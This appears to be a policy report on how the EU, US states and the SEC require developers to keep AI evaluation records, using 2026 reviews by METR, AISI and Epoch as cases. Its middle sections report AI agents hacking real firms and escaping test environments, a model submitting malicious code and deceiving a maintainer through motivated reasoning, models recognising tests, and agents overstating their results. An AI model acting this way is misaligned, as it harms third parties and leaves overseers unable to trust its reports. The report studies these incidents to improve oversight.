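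The Commission may also require a provider to switch off any logging that could record the officials' access, as far as needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. A developer that could watch the test might learn the questions or adjust the model before the next session. With this logging off, the Commission may hold the only record of its evaluation, and the Regulation contains no rule on what the Commission must log. A provider that disputes the result gets access to the file only after the Commission has issued its preliminary findings. It is then entitled to the documents mentioned in those findings, with redactions for confidentiality, but not to the Commission's internal documents. The Regulation leaves open whether an unused transcript from the Commission's own test counts as an internal document.

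The Commission can reopen a case that it closed on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, which reduces the benefit of giving a false answer. But officials must first discover that the answer was false, which usually requires a record that contradicts it.

As with the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, the Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continued, from its end. Each request for information restarts the five-year period, up to a normal maximum of ten years, and court proceedings over a decision can extend that. A company that gave the AI Office a misleading Model Report in September 2026 could face a fine as late as September 2036. If its model went on sale that month, the company would have to keep its descriptions of the evaluations until September 2036, but the transcripts that could prove them wrong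 might be gone by September 2027.

The Regulation does not require a provider that expects an investigation to preserve its records. It also has no equivalent of the retention order that the AI Office can issue to makers of AI systems under its supervision. The Commission can order interim measures before it opens a case, and these might conceivably include an order to preserve evidence, but it would first need preliminary grounds for finding an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage. In practice, transcripts are probably protected only once a company receives an Article 91 request that covers them, because destroying them after that would expose the company to a fine for failing to comply.

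### The first investigations and the research exemption

The Commission may soon use these powers in a formal case. In October 2026 the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had hacked other firms, according to a Euronews report retold in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that the victims were the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and three other firms. By then the Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and could open formal proceedings that month. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026), a second-hand account of Bloomberg's reporting, adds that the decision might slip into January and that OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environments during cybersecurity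 evaluations in July.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these events. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* finds this exclusion both in that definition and in Article 2(8), which limits the scope of the whole Act. If an agent ran on an unreleased model, the model's developer can argue that it was not yet legally a general-purpose model and that the Article 55 duties had not begun.

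The main reply is that Article 55 expressly covers risks from the "development" of a model, a word that would have little purpose if everything before release were exempt. The developer can answer that the word still covers further training of a model already on sale. Both readings are plausible, and the outcome may depend on which model the agents were running on. The exemption would be much harder to claim if the agents ran on a version of a released model with some safeguards removed.

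OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, but that does not clearly require them to keep incident records on unreleased models for five years. Both have agreed to document serious incidents throughout a model's life, which the Code describes as including development before release. But the Code's glossary gives priority to the Act's definitions, so a lawyer could use the same exemption to argue that the five-year rule does not cover an unreleased model.

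For ordinary tests, the exemption would matter most when a developer never releases the model. Once a model is on the market, Article 53 requires the provider to describe how it tested the model, including before release. If the developer abandons the model or uses it only for internal research, a broad reading of the exemption would leave the AI Office with no right to any documentation of those tests.

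## What US state frontier AI laws require developers to keep

Illinois is the third US state with a law for frontier developers, after California and New York (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). All three laws mainly require large developers to publish their safety policies and summaries of their risk assessments, but not to keep the underlying test data. A 2024 California bill and the first version of New York's law also required developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The governor vetoed the California bill, and New York repealed its replicability clause before any developer had to comply with it for long.

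### The vetoed Californian bill

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol describing its tests, safeguards and conditions for shutting the model down. The developer had to keep an unredacted copy, with the dates of all revisions, for as long as the model was available and for five years afterwards. This period could not expire while customers were still using the model, unlike the EU's ten-year periods, which run from market entry.

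The bill also required test records. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. It had to record the tests and results used in that assessment with "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", and keep those records for the same period as the protocol. It had to make them "as and when reasonably possible", so a developer would have found it hard to defend a record written a year later.

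The clause would have required the hypothetical developer whose model solved 3 of 40 hacking tasks to keep the tasks, prompts, tools, limits and scoring code, because nobody could repeat the test without them. The developer might not have had to keep the 400 transcripts, because "test results", like "results" in the EU Code, could mean only the scores. The clause covered only tests used in the assessment, so the developer could have left an abandoned run unrecorded. The bill, like the Code, also let developers discard the model version they had tested.

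From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year, with access to unredacted materials as necessary. The attorney general could have demanded unredacted versions of the protocol and the audit report. The California Legislature gave the attorney general no such right to the test records, so the state would have had to rely on the auditor's account of them or sue.

The bill's best-known penalty, a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute and 30% for later violations, would seldom have applied to missing records. It applied only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that lost its test records without causing either risked a court order, damages and legal costs. Poor records could still have counted against a developer after a disaster, because the bill made the quality of its documentation relevant to whether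 it had taken reasonable care.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy's page *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

### What SB 53 preserves

A year later, Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which has been in force since January 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. When they release a model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and the results. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a separate summary of the risks of using their models internally, normally every three months.

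The duty to keep records applies only to redactions. A developer may redact these published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and "retain the unredacted information for five years".

On the natural reading, that information is whatever the developer redacted from the document. If the report describes the 40 hacking tasks but redacts the names of the software they target, the developer must keep the names. The transcripts were never in the report, so the developer can delete them the next day. If the report states only that the model adds little danger, and redacts nothing, the developer has nothing to keep. A developer that writes a vague summary therefore has to keep fewer records than one that writes a detailed report and redacts the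 dangerous parts.

The Act doesn't specify when the five years begin or give any official a right to see the redacted information. A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a false or misleading statement about its risks, fails to report a serious incident or breaks its own framework. Failing to keep the redacted information is not on this list of violations.

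The rule against breaking one's own framework could create a record-keeping duty, but only if the developer volunteers for it. If a developer promises in its framework to keep all evaluation transcripts for five years, deleting them early would expose it to a fine. But it can drop the promise if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 also omits a smaller record-keeping duty from the vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to keep employees' internal safety complaints, and the company's responses, for at least seven years. SB 53 requires large developers to run a similar complaints channel and share its contents with directors every quarter, but it sets no retention period for those records.

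### How New York lost its replicability clause

New York's legislature narrowed the record-keeping duty in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act shortly before passing it on 12 June 2025. The 3 June text, on the New York State Senate's website, required records of the tests used in "any assessment" of a frontier model, and an annual independent audit. The 9 June text limited the records to assessments that the Act or the developer's own protocol required, and dropped the audit requirement. The dates of the two texts come from Open States, a legislative database.

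The governor signed that narrower text in December 2025, and AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces it. Its replicability clause otherwise follows SB 1047 almost word for word, including the requirement to keep records for as long as the model is deployed plus five years. State officials could demand the safety protocol, but the Act gave neither them nor anyone else an express right to the test records. Any breach of the section containing the clause, including failure to keep those records, could bring a penalty of up to $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat, even if no one was harmed. Under SB 1047's formula, a developer's first fine for the cheapest model the bill covered would have been about the same size, but it would have applied only if there was harm or an imminent threat.

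New York's amending bill, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed on 8 January, repeals the original article and replaces it with one that has no replicability clause. The new article instead has California's rule that a developer that redacts a published document must keep the redacted information for five years. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that California's text replaced much of the original.

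The original Act entered into force on 19 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act enters into force*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York's duty to keep replicable test records was therefore in force, on paper, for eight days.

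The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It cuts the maximum fines to a tenth of the original amounts, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like the original, it does not list failing to keep records as a violation. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may make rules to implement the Act and may consider further "reporting or publication requirements". The office could argue that it may require developers to keep test records because it cannot enforce the ban on false statements without them. A developer could make a strong objection that the legislature had just repealed that duty.

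### What Illinois auditors may see

Illinois's law includes the audit requirement that the other two states dropped. From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its framework, published the required reports and avoided false statements about risk. The House passed the bill 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026.

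Auditors may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for this work, including unredacted versions of everything published. An auditor checking whether "3 of 40" was an honest summary could reasonably ask for the transcripts. No other state law in force gives an outsider this much access to test evidence.

The Act does not require the developer to have any transcripts. A company that ran the test in January 2028 and deleted the transcripts in February could truthfully tell an auditor in December that it had none. The auditor must describe the kind of information it reviewed, so it could report that the transcripts were missing. But the deletion would break the law only if the company had promised in its own framework to keep them.

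Developers may also make auditors work on company premises and restrict them from taking notes, copying documents or keeping them. They have good reason to, because a transcript of a successful break-in is dangerous and commercially sensitive. But an auditor who leaves without copies cannot later prove what the company showed. Financial auditors, by contrast, must keep the working papers that support their opinions. The Act requires AI auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which an auditor could cite when asking to keep papers, but it does not specify what happens if the developer refuses.

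Illinois requires the developer to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years. The developer must also keep redacted information for five years, as in California and New York. State officials can see only a redacted version of the report, so the developer and its auditor may be the only ones who ever read all of it. California's SB 1047 would have entitled the state's attorney general to the full version. A developer that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a repeat violation, but the Illinois Act lists no fine for discarding the report.

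### Why legislators chose publication

Publication requirements were less demanding for the companies. In its findings for SB 53, the California Legislature observed that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all gave consistent and sufficient information. Making that practice compulsory would raise the standard for developers that had fallen short without changing much for the rest. Opposition to the bill also led to cuts. A committee analysis by the California State Assembly explains that amendments meant to meet opponents' concerns removed audits that SB 53 would have required from 2030, and simplified its disclosures. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists testing disclosures among the requirements that SB 53 left out. Even before those cuts, the bill relied more on disclosure than on mandates. An earlier analysis by the California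 State Assembly notes that developers would have had to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but would not have been required to have that ability.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the original bill lacked "adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. That is a fair complaint about the replicability clause, because "sufficient detail" could mean a ten-page description of the method or a complete copy of the code and the computers' settings, and a company that guessed wrong risked a $10 million penalty. The state could have addressed this by listing the files to keep. Requiring records also costs less than requiring an audit, because a developer must already have the prompts, settings and scoring code to run the test.

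Publication has advantages over a private archive. Anyone can read a published framework and compare it with a competitor's, and outsiders can save a copy, which makes it hard for the company to rewrite the document unnoticed. A company that privately keeps thousands of transcripts of hacking or weapons tasks has to guard them against theft.

A reader cannot check a published result without the records behind it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit as a move "from transparency to verification", because the state no longer relies solely on what developers write about themselves. Illinois also requires summaries in a machine-readable format to help people verify claims about models. A computer could use these summaries to compare a result such as "3 of 40" with other companies' figures, but it could not detect from the summaries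 alone that the scoring code had skipped half of the attempts.

All three laws also ban misleading statements, but this ban has the same weakness. Suppose a former engineer reports that the developer knew about the skipped attempts. The attorney general would have to show that the published figure was materially misleading, and the developer could reply that it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. The transcripts would show whether the figure was wrong, and internal messages might show who knew. None of the laws requires the developer to keep either, so the main evidence could be the conflicting accounts of the engineer and the developer.

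The last column of the table gives the penalty for failing to keep the records. Where a law lists no such penalty, the column shows the maximum fine for other violations in brackets.

| Law | What developers must keep | How long | Who may see it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Safety protocol, replicable test records, audit report | While the model is available, plus 5 years | Auditor, as necessary; attorney general, protocol and audit report only | Compute-based fine if there is harm or imminent threat; otherwise court orders and damages |
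| California SB 53 | Information redacted from published documents | 5 years | Nobody specified | None listed ($1 million) |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 version (repealed) | Safety protocol, replicable test records | While the model is deployed, plus 5 years | State officials, protocol only | Up to $10 million, then $30 million |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Information redacted from published documents | 5 years | Nobody specified | None listed ($1 million, then $3 million) |
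| Illinois SB 315 | Redacted information; audit report | 5 years; while the model is deployed, plus 5 years | Auditor, unredacted materials; state officials, redacted audit report | None listed ($1 million, then $3 million) |

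## What reviewers of frontier AI could and could not check in 2026

The European Commission gained the power to demand developers' records in August 2026, but outside reviews of frontier AI that year still relied mostly on voluntary access. Three pieces of work from October show how much a review depends on the records available. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a company's risk report without seeing the data behind it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) replayed one of its own tests that had gone wrong. Epoch AI, a research group, gave AI agents a research problem and found that the agents' write-ups overstated the results.

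Each is a single review with willing participants. Anthropic gave METR its internal report, AISI investigated itself, and Epoch ran its own experiment, so we can learn little from them about how a review would go at a company that did not want one.

### A risk report without the data behind it

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model acts in ways its developer did not intend, and concluded that the risk from its models was low as of July. The company published a redacted version of the report and kept a fuller version private. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) for METR. They relied only on the fuller version and describe their review as "relatively lightweight".

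Reviewers could judge whether the evidence Anthropic described supported its conclusions, but they had to trust that Anthropic had described that evidence accurately and completely. The table applies this distinction to three of the report's eight main claims.

| Anthropic's claim | What METR could judge from the report | Records needed to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| The models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities" | Whether the tests described were demanding enough | Test transcripts, or the model itself to repeat the tests |
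| Severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely | Whether the methods described would have found it | Training records and transcripts of the alignment tests |
| Safeguards are likely to limit catastrophic harm from known misalignment | Whether the monitoring described has gaps | Monitoring logs, including cases the monitors missed |

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. Capability is easier for outsiders to check than the other two, because outsiders with access to a model can test it themselves. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it drew on its own measurements of that model, but it had no such independent evidence for the October review.

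Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Better records would only partly solve this problem, because they would not make the evidence from weak tests any stronger.

The withheld material mattered most for monitoring, the checks Anthropic runs on what its models do inside the company. Examples that appeared only in the fuller version led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so even a careful public reader would have judged it too favourably. But Anthropic had chosen those examples, and METR had no logs to show how typical they were.

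Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR states that the company's feedback led only to minor changes and altered no conclusions.

### More access, with more redactions

METR got much better access for its next project, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive non-public data and a private version of its Risk Report. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold in July.

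Readers could see little of the evidence for the wider assessment. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is reasonable because a detailed account of how one laboratory speeds up its research could help competitors do the same. However, a company could give the same reason for withholding evidence that is merely embarrassing, and outsiders cannot tell the difference.

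The agreement gave METR some protection against misleading redactions. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second reviewer would be most useful for such evidence, and could not interpret it from a description in a table.

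### Replaying a test that went wrong

AISI had far more complete records of its July incident. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a cybersecurity test and tried to deceive the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test. AISI found no real-world harm.

The technical report quoted by Willison (2026) counts 19 instances of unsanctioned action across 122 attempts at two challenges, between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that security staff discovered the problem on 28 July when they noticed unusual data transfers leaving the research systems. AISI then searched about 40,000 older transcripts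 for similar behaviour (iTnews, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*), which it could do only because it had kept them.

The test settings showed that AISI had deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet and switched off its cyber safeguards, so the model had not broken out of a closed system. But in August AISI still did not know "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). If the model had lacked the information to know that its target was real, better instructions might have prevented the incident.

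To investigate, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the scenario from the saved transcript. A long task produces more text than a model can handle at once, so the test system periodically replaces the history with a summary, and the model continues from there. The replay made use of this process in four steps:

1. The researchers picked a point in the transcript just before a key action and produced a summary of everything up to then, using the same process as the original test.
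2. They edited the summary to add facts, such as that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test.
3. They either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it directly whether the action would be in scope and whether it would harm anyone.
4. When the model used a tool, a simulator with no internet access invented the reply, based on information in the original transcripts.

After about four edits on average, most of Mythos 5's responses described the action as harmful and outside the task. Yet the model continued the attack in every observed sample, even with 16 edits. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Missing information therefore does not fully explain the attacks.

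The transcript also included the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Mythos 5 often wrote that the maintainer was simulated, but its reasons were poor. For example, it took a file meant for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found favoured continuing the task. The researchers concluded that the model was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning", a finding that a record of its commands alone could not have supported.

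### What the replay could not recover

The replay could not reproduce the live internet or the people on it. A simulator invented plausible replies instead, and some models noticed. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from the replay results because it suspected a simulation too often for them to trust its behaviour. A complete transcript of the original event does not solve this problem, because the model being tested can still recognise the replay as artificial.

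The model's beliefs in July also remain uncertain. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they relied heavily on the model's own reasoning and answers, which they had no clear way to verify. The transcript shows that Mythos 5 wrote that its target was simulated, but it does not show that this belief caused the attack.

The researchers also could not determine the underlying cause. They suspected that training had rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they lacked the information about training needed to test this. Anthropic would be the natural source of those records.

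The researchers also could not tell from a single transcript how common the behaviour was, so they built 100 new simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted the final stage of an attack in 60% of samples, compared with 1% or less for three later Anthropic models. But the later models suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, so the researchers could not tell whether these models were better behaved or just better at recognising tests.

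The replay required the transcript, the original summarising process and a working copy of Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off. If Anthropic had withdrawn the model in August, AISI could not have tested why the recorded events happened, although it could still have read the transcript.

AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could read unredacted transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted ones. The published excerpts conceal details such as the maintainer's identity and the test's codename. Anthropic published its own analysis, and AISI was sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review. Review by three organisations is a much stronger check when they all read the original transcripts rather than the same summary.

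### Anthropic's account of its own archive

In a separate set of incidents, Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic then had to search its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents.

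That scan missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found the set in August while gathering files for METR, along with a fourth incident in it, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

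Anthropic's account shows that a large archive can be incomplete for practical purposes if nobody has a reliable index of which tests ran under which conditions. The company discovered the gap because it was preparing files for an outsider. The fourth incident was discovered about seven months after it happened. If the retention period had been six months, the EU's minimum for logs of high-risk systems, the transcript could already have been deleted.

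In the second pass, one of Anthropic's models judged the conduct of others. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of these incidents, because Mythos 5's invalid reasoning would have seemed to justify its actions. A later reviewer would therefore want to know which model performed the scan, what instructions it had, and how often people checked its verdicts. For an initial eight weeks, Anthropic has given METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information with it.

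### When AI agents write up their own research

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch experiment that tested whether AI agents could carry out a research project from start to finish. The agents had to invent a way of training AI models that worked as well as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention that lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. They had never seen the paper that introduced that method, and they could run experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time.

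The best agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and one based on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents' write-ups overstated these results. Epoch could recognise the exaggeration because it had a measured result to compare with the agents' claims. A reader with only the write-ups would have been misled about what AI can do.

The evidence comes from one research problem and a few models, so it does not establish how often AI-written reports are wrong, and human researchers exaggerate too. But Epoch's problem had a clear numerical measure of success, which much research lacks. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most tests of AI researchers cover only narrow tasks whose results are easy to verify. In its two case studies, agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions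 rejected both results. When research has no simple score, a reviewer has to work through the experiments, including those the write-up leaves out.

The same problem will affect safety evidence as developers hand more of their testing to agents. Suppose an agent runs the 40 hacking tasks from the earlier example, repairs the scoring code and drafts the paragraph that reports 3 successes. If the developer keeps only that paragraph and the agent's research notes, reviewers will have only the agent's own account of its work. Keeping the transcripts, the scoring code from before and after the repair, and the abandoned runs would let someone else recompute the figure.

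Each entry also needs to show whether a person or a model made it. If an agent changed attempt 212 from a pass to a fail while using an engineer's account, an ordinary audit trail would name the engineer, who might never have looked at the attempt. A more useful entry would name the model, its version and anyone who approved the change. If that version later proved to overstate results, the developer could find every record it had written.

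The summaries used in long tasks need the same label. Järviniemi and colleagues report that such summaries contributed to the July incident. A summary may present a guess as a fact, and the model then relies on it for hours. If an archive kept the summaries but discarded the earlier text, reviewers would have the mistake without the evidence against it.

Labelling authorship will often be awkward because people and models edit each other's drafts. A simple "human" or "AI" tag on a finished document would give reviewers little information. A version history that attributes each change would show who wrote what in most mixed cases, and software can record it automatically if people and agents work under separate accounts.

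## Broker-dealer records in the United States

US stockbrokers already have to record who entered an order, when, and for which account. Two rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, set record-keeping duties for broker-dealers. A broker buys and sells securities, such as shares and bonds, for customers, while a dealer trades for its own account. Many firms do both. Rule 17a-3 lists the records that a broker-dealer must create, and Rule 17a-4 governs how long it must keep them and in what form.

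### A record of every order

Rule 17a-3, reproduced in eCFR's *Records to be made by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, requires each firm to keep a blotter, an itemised daily record of all purchases and sales, with the account, the price and the other party to each trade. The firm must also write a memorandum, usually called an order ticket, for every customer order, "whether executed or unexecuted". The ticket shows the terms of the order, any change or cancellation, the times the firm received the order and sent it for execution, and the people who handled it.

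Broker-dealers must keep records of orders, even those that were cancelled or never led to a trade. An AI developer under a similar duty would have to record every evaluation run, including the ones it abandoned.

Firms create these records during each trade, before anyone knows which trades will matter. Nobody will ever look at most of the tickets, but if a customer complains two years later, the firm already has a ticket written with no complaint in mind. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, decide after a test which results are relevant enough to report. Routine creation also costs less than it may seem to, because a firm needs most of these records to run its business. The SEC's *3235-0279 Supporting Statement (2025 Extension)* (2025) describes them as mostly standard records that "any prudent individual" in the business would keep.

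A trade also leaves records in several places. The firm keeps copies of the confirmations for its customers' trades, and if the other party is also a broker-dealer, it has its own blotter. Anyone who falsifies a ticket risks being contradicted by these other records. A developer that tests its own model in-house has no counterparty keeping separate records, so its records need stronger protection to be equally convincing.

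### Retention periods

Under Rule 17a-4, as given in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, a firm must keep blotters for at least six years and order tickets for at least three. Both must be easily accessible for the first two years. The firm must keep its charter and minute books for as long as it or any successor exists. A firm that leaves the business must still keep its records for the rest of each period, whereas the EU AI Act lets member states decide what happens to a bankrupt provider's documents.

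The rule requires firms to keep reports on unusual activity in customer accounts for 18 months, or be able to generate them again on request. If a firm has changed its system and can no longer reproduce a report in its original format, it must explain each change that affected the result. AI developers face the same problem when they rescore old transcripts with new scoring code.

Firms must also keep communications for three years, but the rule is much less clear about which ones. A firm must keep the originals of messages it receives and copies of messages it sends, including internal ones, "relating to its business as such". The rule has used that phrase since 1961 without defining it, according to Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking*.

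### One altered ticket in two systems

Until the SEC amended Rule 17a-4 in October 2022, broker-dealers that kept their records electronically had to use write-once (WORM) storage. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), a guide for small firms, explains that since January 2023 they may instead use a system that permits changes if it keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail and can recreate the original record.

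Suppose a broker manages accounts A and B for two customers. At 10:14 the owner of account A orders 1,000 shares, and the firm buys them at $40. By the close of trading the price has fallen to $34, a loss of $6,000. At 16:40 the broker changes the account on the order ticket from A to B, to shift the loss to a customer who rarely reads statements.

In WORM storage, the broker cannot change the 10:14 ticket and can only add another that names account B. An examiner would then find two tickets for one purchase. The firm must also run a separate audit system that accounts for the entry of records and any changes to them.

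An audit-trail system lets the broker change the ticket, so anyone who opens it sees account B. The trail also records that the ticket named account A until this broker changed it at 16:40. If the broker deletes the ticket, it disappears from view, but the system must still be able to recreate it.

| | WORM storage | Audit-trail system |
|---|---|---|
| What the examiner finds | Original ticket and a conflicting new one | One ticket naming account B, with its history |
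| Evidence of who made the change | Separate audit system | The trail itself |
| Effect of trying to delete the ticket | None | Ticket disappears from view, but the firm can recreate it |
| What a forger would have to defeat | The block on overwriting | The controls that protect the trail |

WORM storage protects a single file more strongly because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change, while an audit trail gives a fuller account of what happened. The SEC's main argument for allowing the audit trail was that many firms could meet the requirement with systems they already used for business. But the rule doesn't require cryptographic proof that the trail is intact, so an examiner has to trust the firm's controls over it.

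Both systems protect a ticket only after they receive it. If the firm copied its tickets into WORM storage at midnight, the storage would preserve the false version the broker created at 16:40.

The audit trail must identify the individual who made a change "if applicable", so a firm could argue that no individual was involved when an AI agent altered a ticket. However, the rule also requires any other information needed to establish that the record is authentic, which might include the program's name and version.

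### Getting the records out

A firm's storage system must automatically verify that its processes for storing and retaining records are complete and accurate. The rule leaves the method to the firm. For example, the archive could count the order tickets it receives each day and compare the total with the number the trading system sent. This check would detect a ticket lost on the way to the archive, but not an order that a broker accepted on a private phone and never entered.

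The firm also needs a backup system that meets the same requirements, or some other redundancy that keeps the records accessible if the main system fails.

When SEC staff ask for a stored record, the firm must provide it immediately. Since the 2022 amendments, it has also had to supply the record and any audit trail in a "reasonably usable electronic format", which the SEC explains as a format compatible with commonly used software. The format matters because a reviewer who received the 400 transcripts from the earlier hacking example as scanned pages could read them but would struggle to search or rescore them.

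Someone must also promise in writing to supply the records if the firm fails to. Before the amendments, only an outside party with its own access to the archive could make this promise. A firm may now designate a senior executive instead, who can name up to two other employees as substitutes and up to three specialists to help. The promise goes on file with the firm's examining authority, which for most firms is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's own regulator.

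The change reduced independence somewhat, because an executive has more reason than an outsider to delay an embarrassing request. But an outsider with permanent access to every record is a security risk, which would be serious if the records were transcripts of weapons tests.

Firms that rent servers from a cloud provider also need the provider to promise that it will not obstruct the SEC's access to their records. The simplest version of this promise is available only if the firm can reach its records without the provider's help, which rules out a firm that must first ask the provider to decrypt them.

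### Messages on private phones

These safeguards don't help with messages that never enter the firm's system. In December 2021 J.P. Morgan Securities, the broker-dealer arm of JPMorgan Chase, admitted that its employees had often discussed securities business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email from at least January 2018 to November 2020. The firm had kept none of these messages. According to the SEC's *JPMorgan Admits to Widespread Recordkeeping Failures* (2021), the practice was firm-wide and included the supervisors responsible for enforcing the firm's policies. The firm paid a $125 million penalty.

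The missing messages affected other cases. During those years the firm received subpoenas and voluntary requests in many SEC investigations, and it often answered without searching employees' personal devices. It acknowledged that investigators received some evidence late and some not at all.

The case began a sweep of the industry for such "off-channel" messages. The SEC (2026) counts 95 actions since fiscal year 2022, which began in October 2021, with penalties totaling $2.3 billion, an average of about $24 million per action. Broker-dealers did not pay the whole sum, because the sweep also covered investment advisers, who have their own record-keeping rule. Choe and Patrone (2026), in *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss*, date the last major settlements to January 2025, with penalties of between $600,000 and $12 million.

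### The 47 million deleted messages

J.P. Morgan Securities also deleted about 47 million electronic communications that it had saved, from some 8,700 mailboxes, according to the SEC's order of June 2023, as quoted in NYU SEED, a database of SEC enforcement cases. The deleted messages dated from 1 January to 23 April 2018, months for which the firm had also failed to capture some other business messages.

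The deletion was an accident. JD Supra traces it to a project that began in 2016 to clear out documents the firm no longer needed, some of them from the 1970s. The software repeatedly failed to delete them. While troubleshooting in June 2019, employees ran deletion tasks covering several periods, including early 2018. They believed this was safe because the firm's archiving vendor had said in writing that a default setting protected recent messages. But the vendor had never applied that setting to the retail bank's email domain.

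At the time, Rule 17a-4 required firms to keep electronic records in write-once, read-many (WORM) storage. If the firm's archive had complied, the deletion tasks would have failed without deleting anything. The firm relied on a written assurance, but a trial deletion of a few dummy messages could have exposed the fault. Drug regulators require validation that addresses this kind of mistake.

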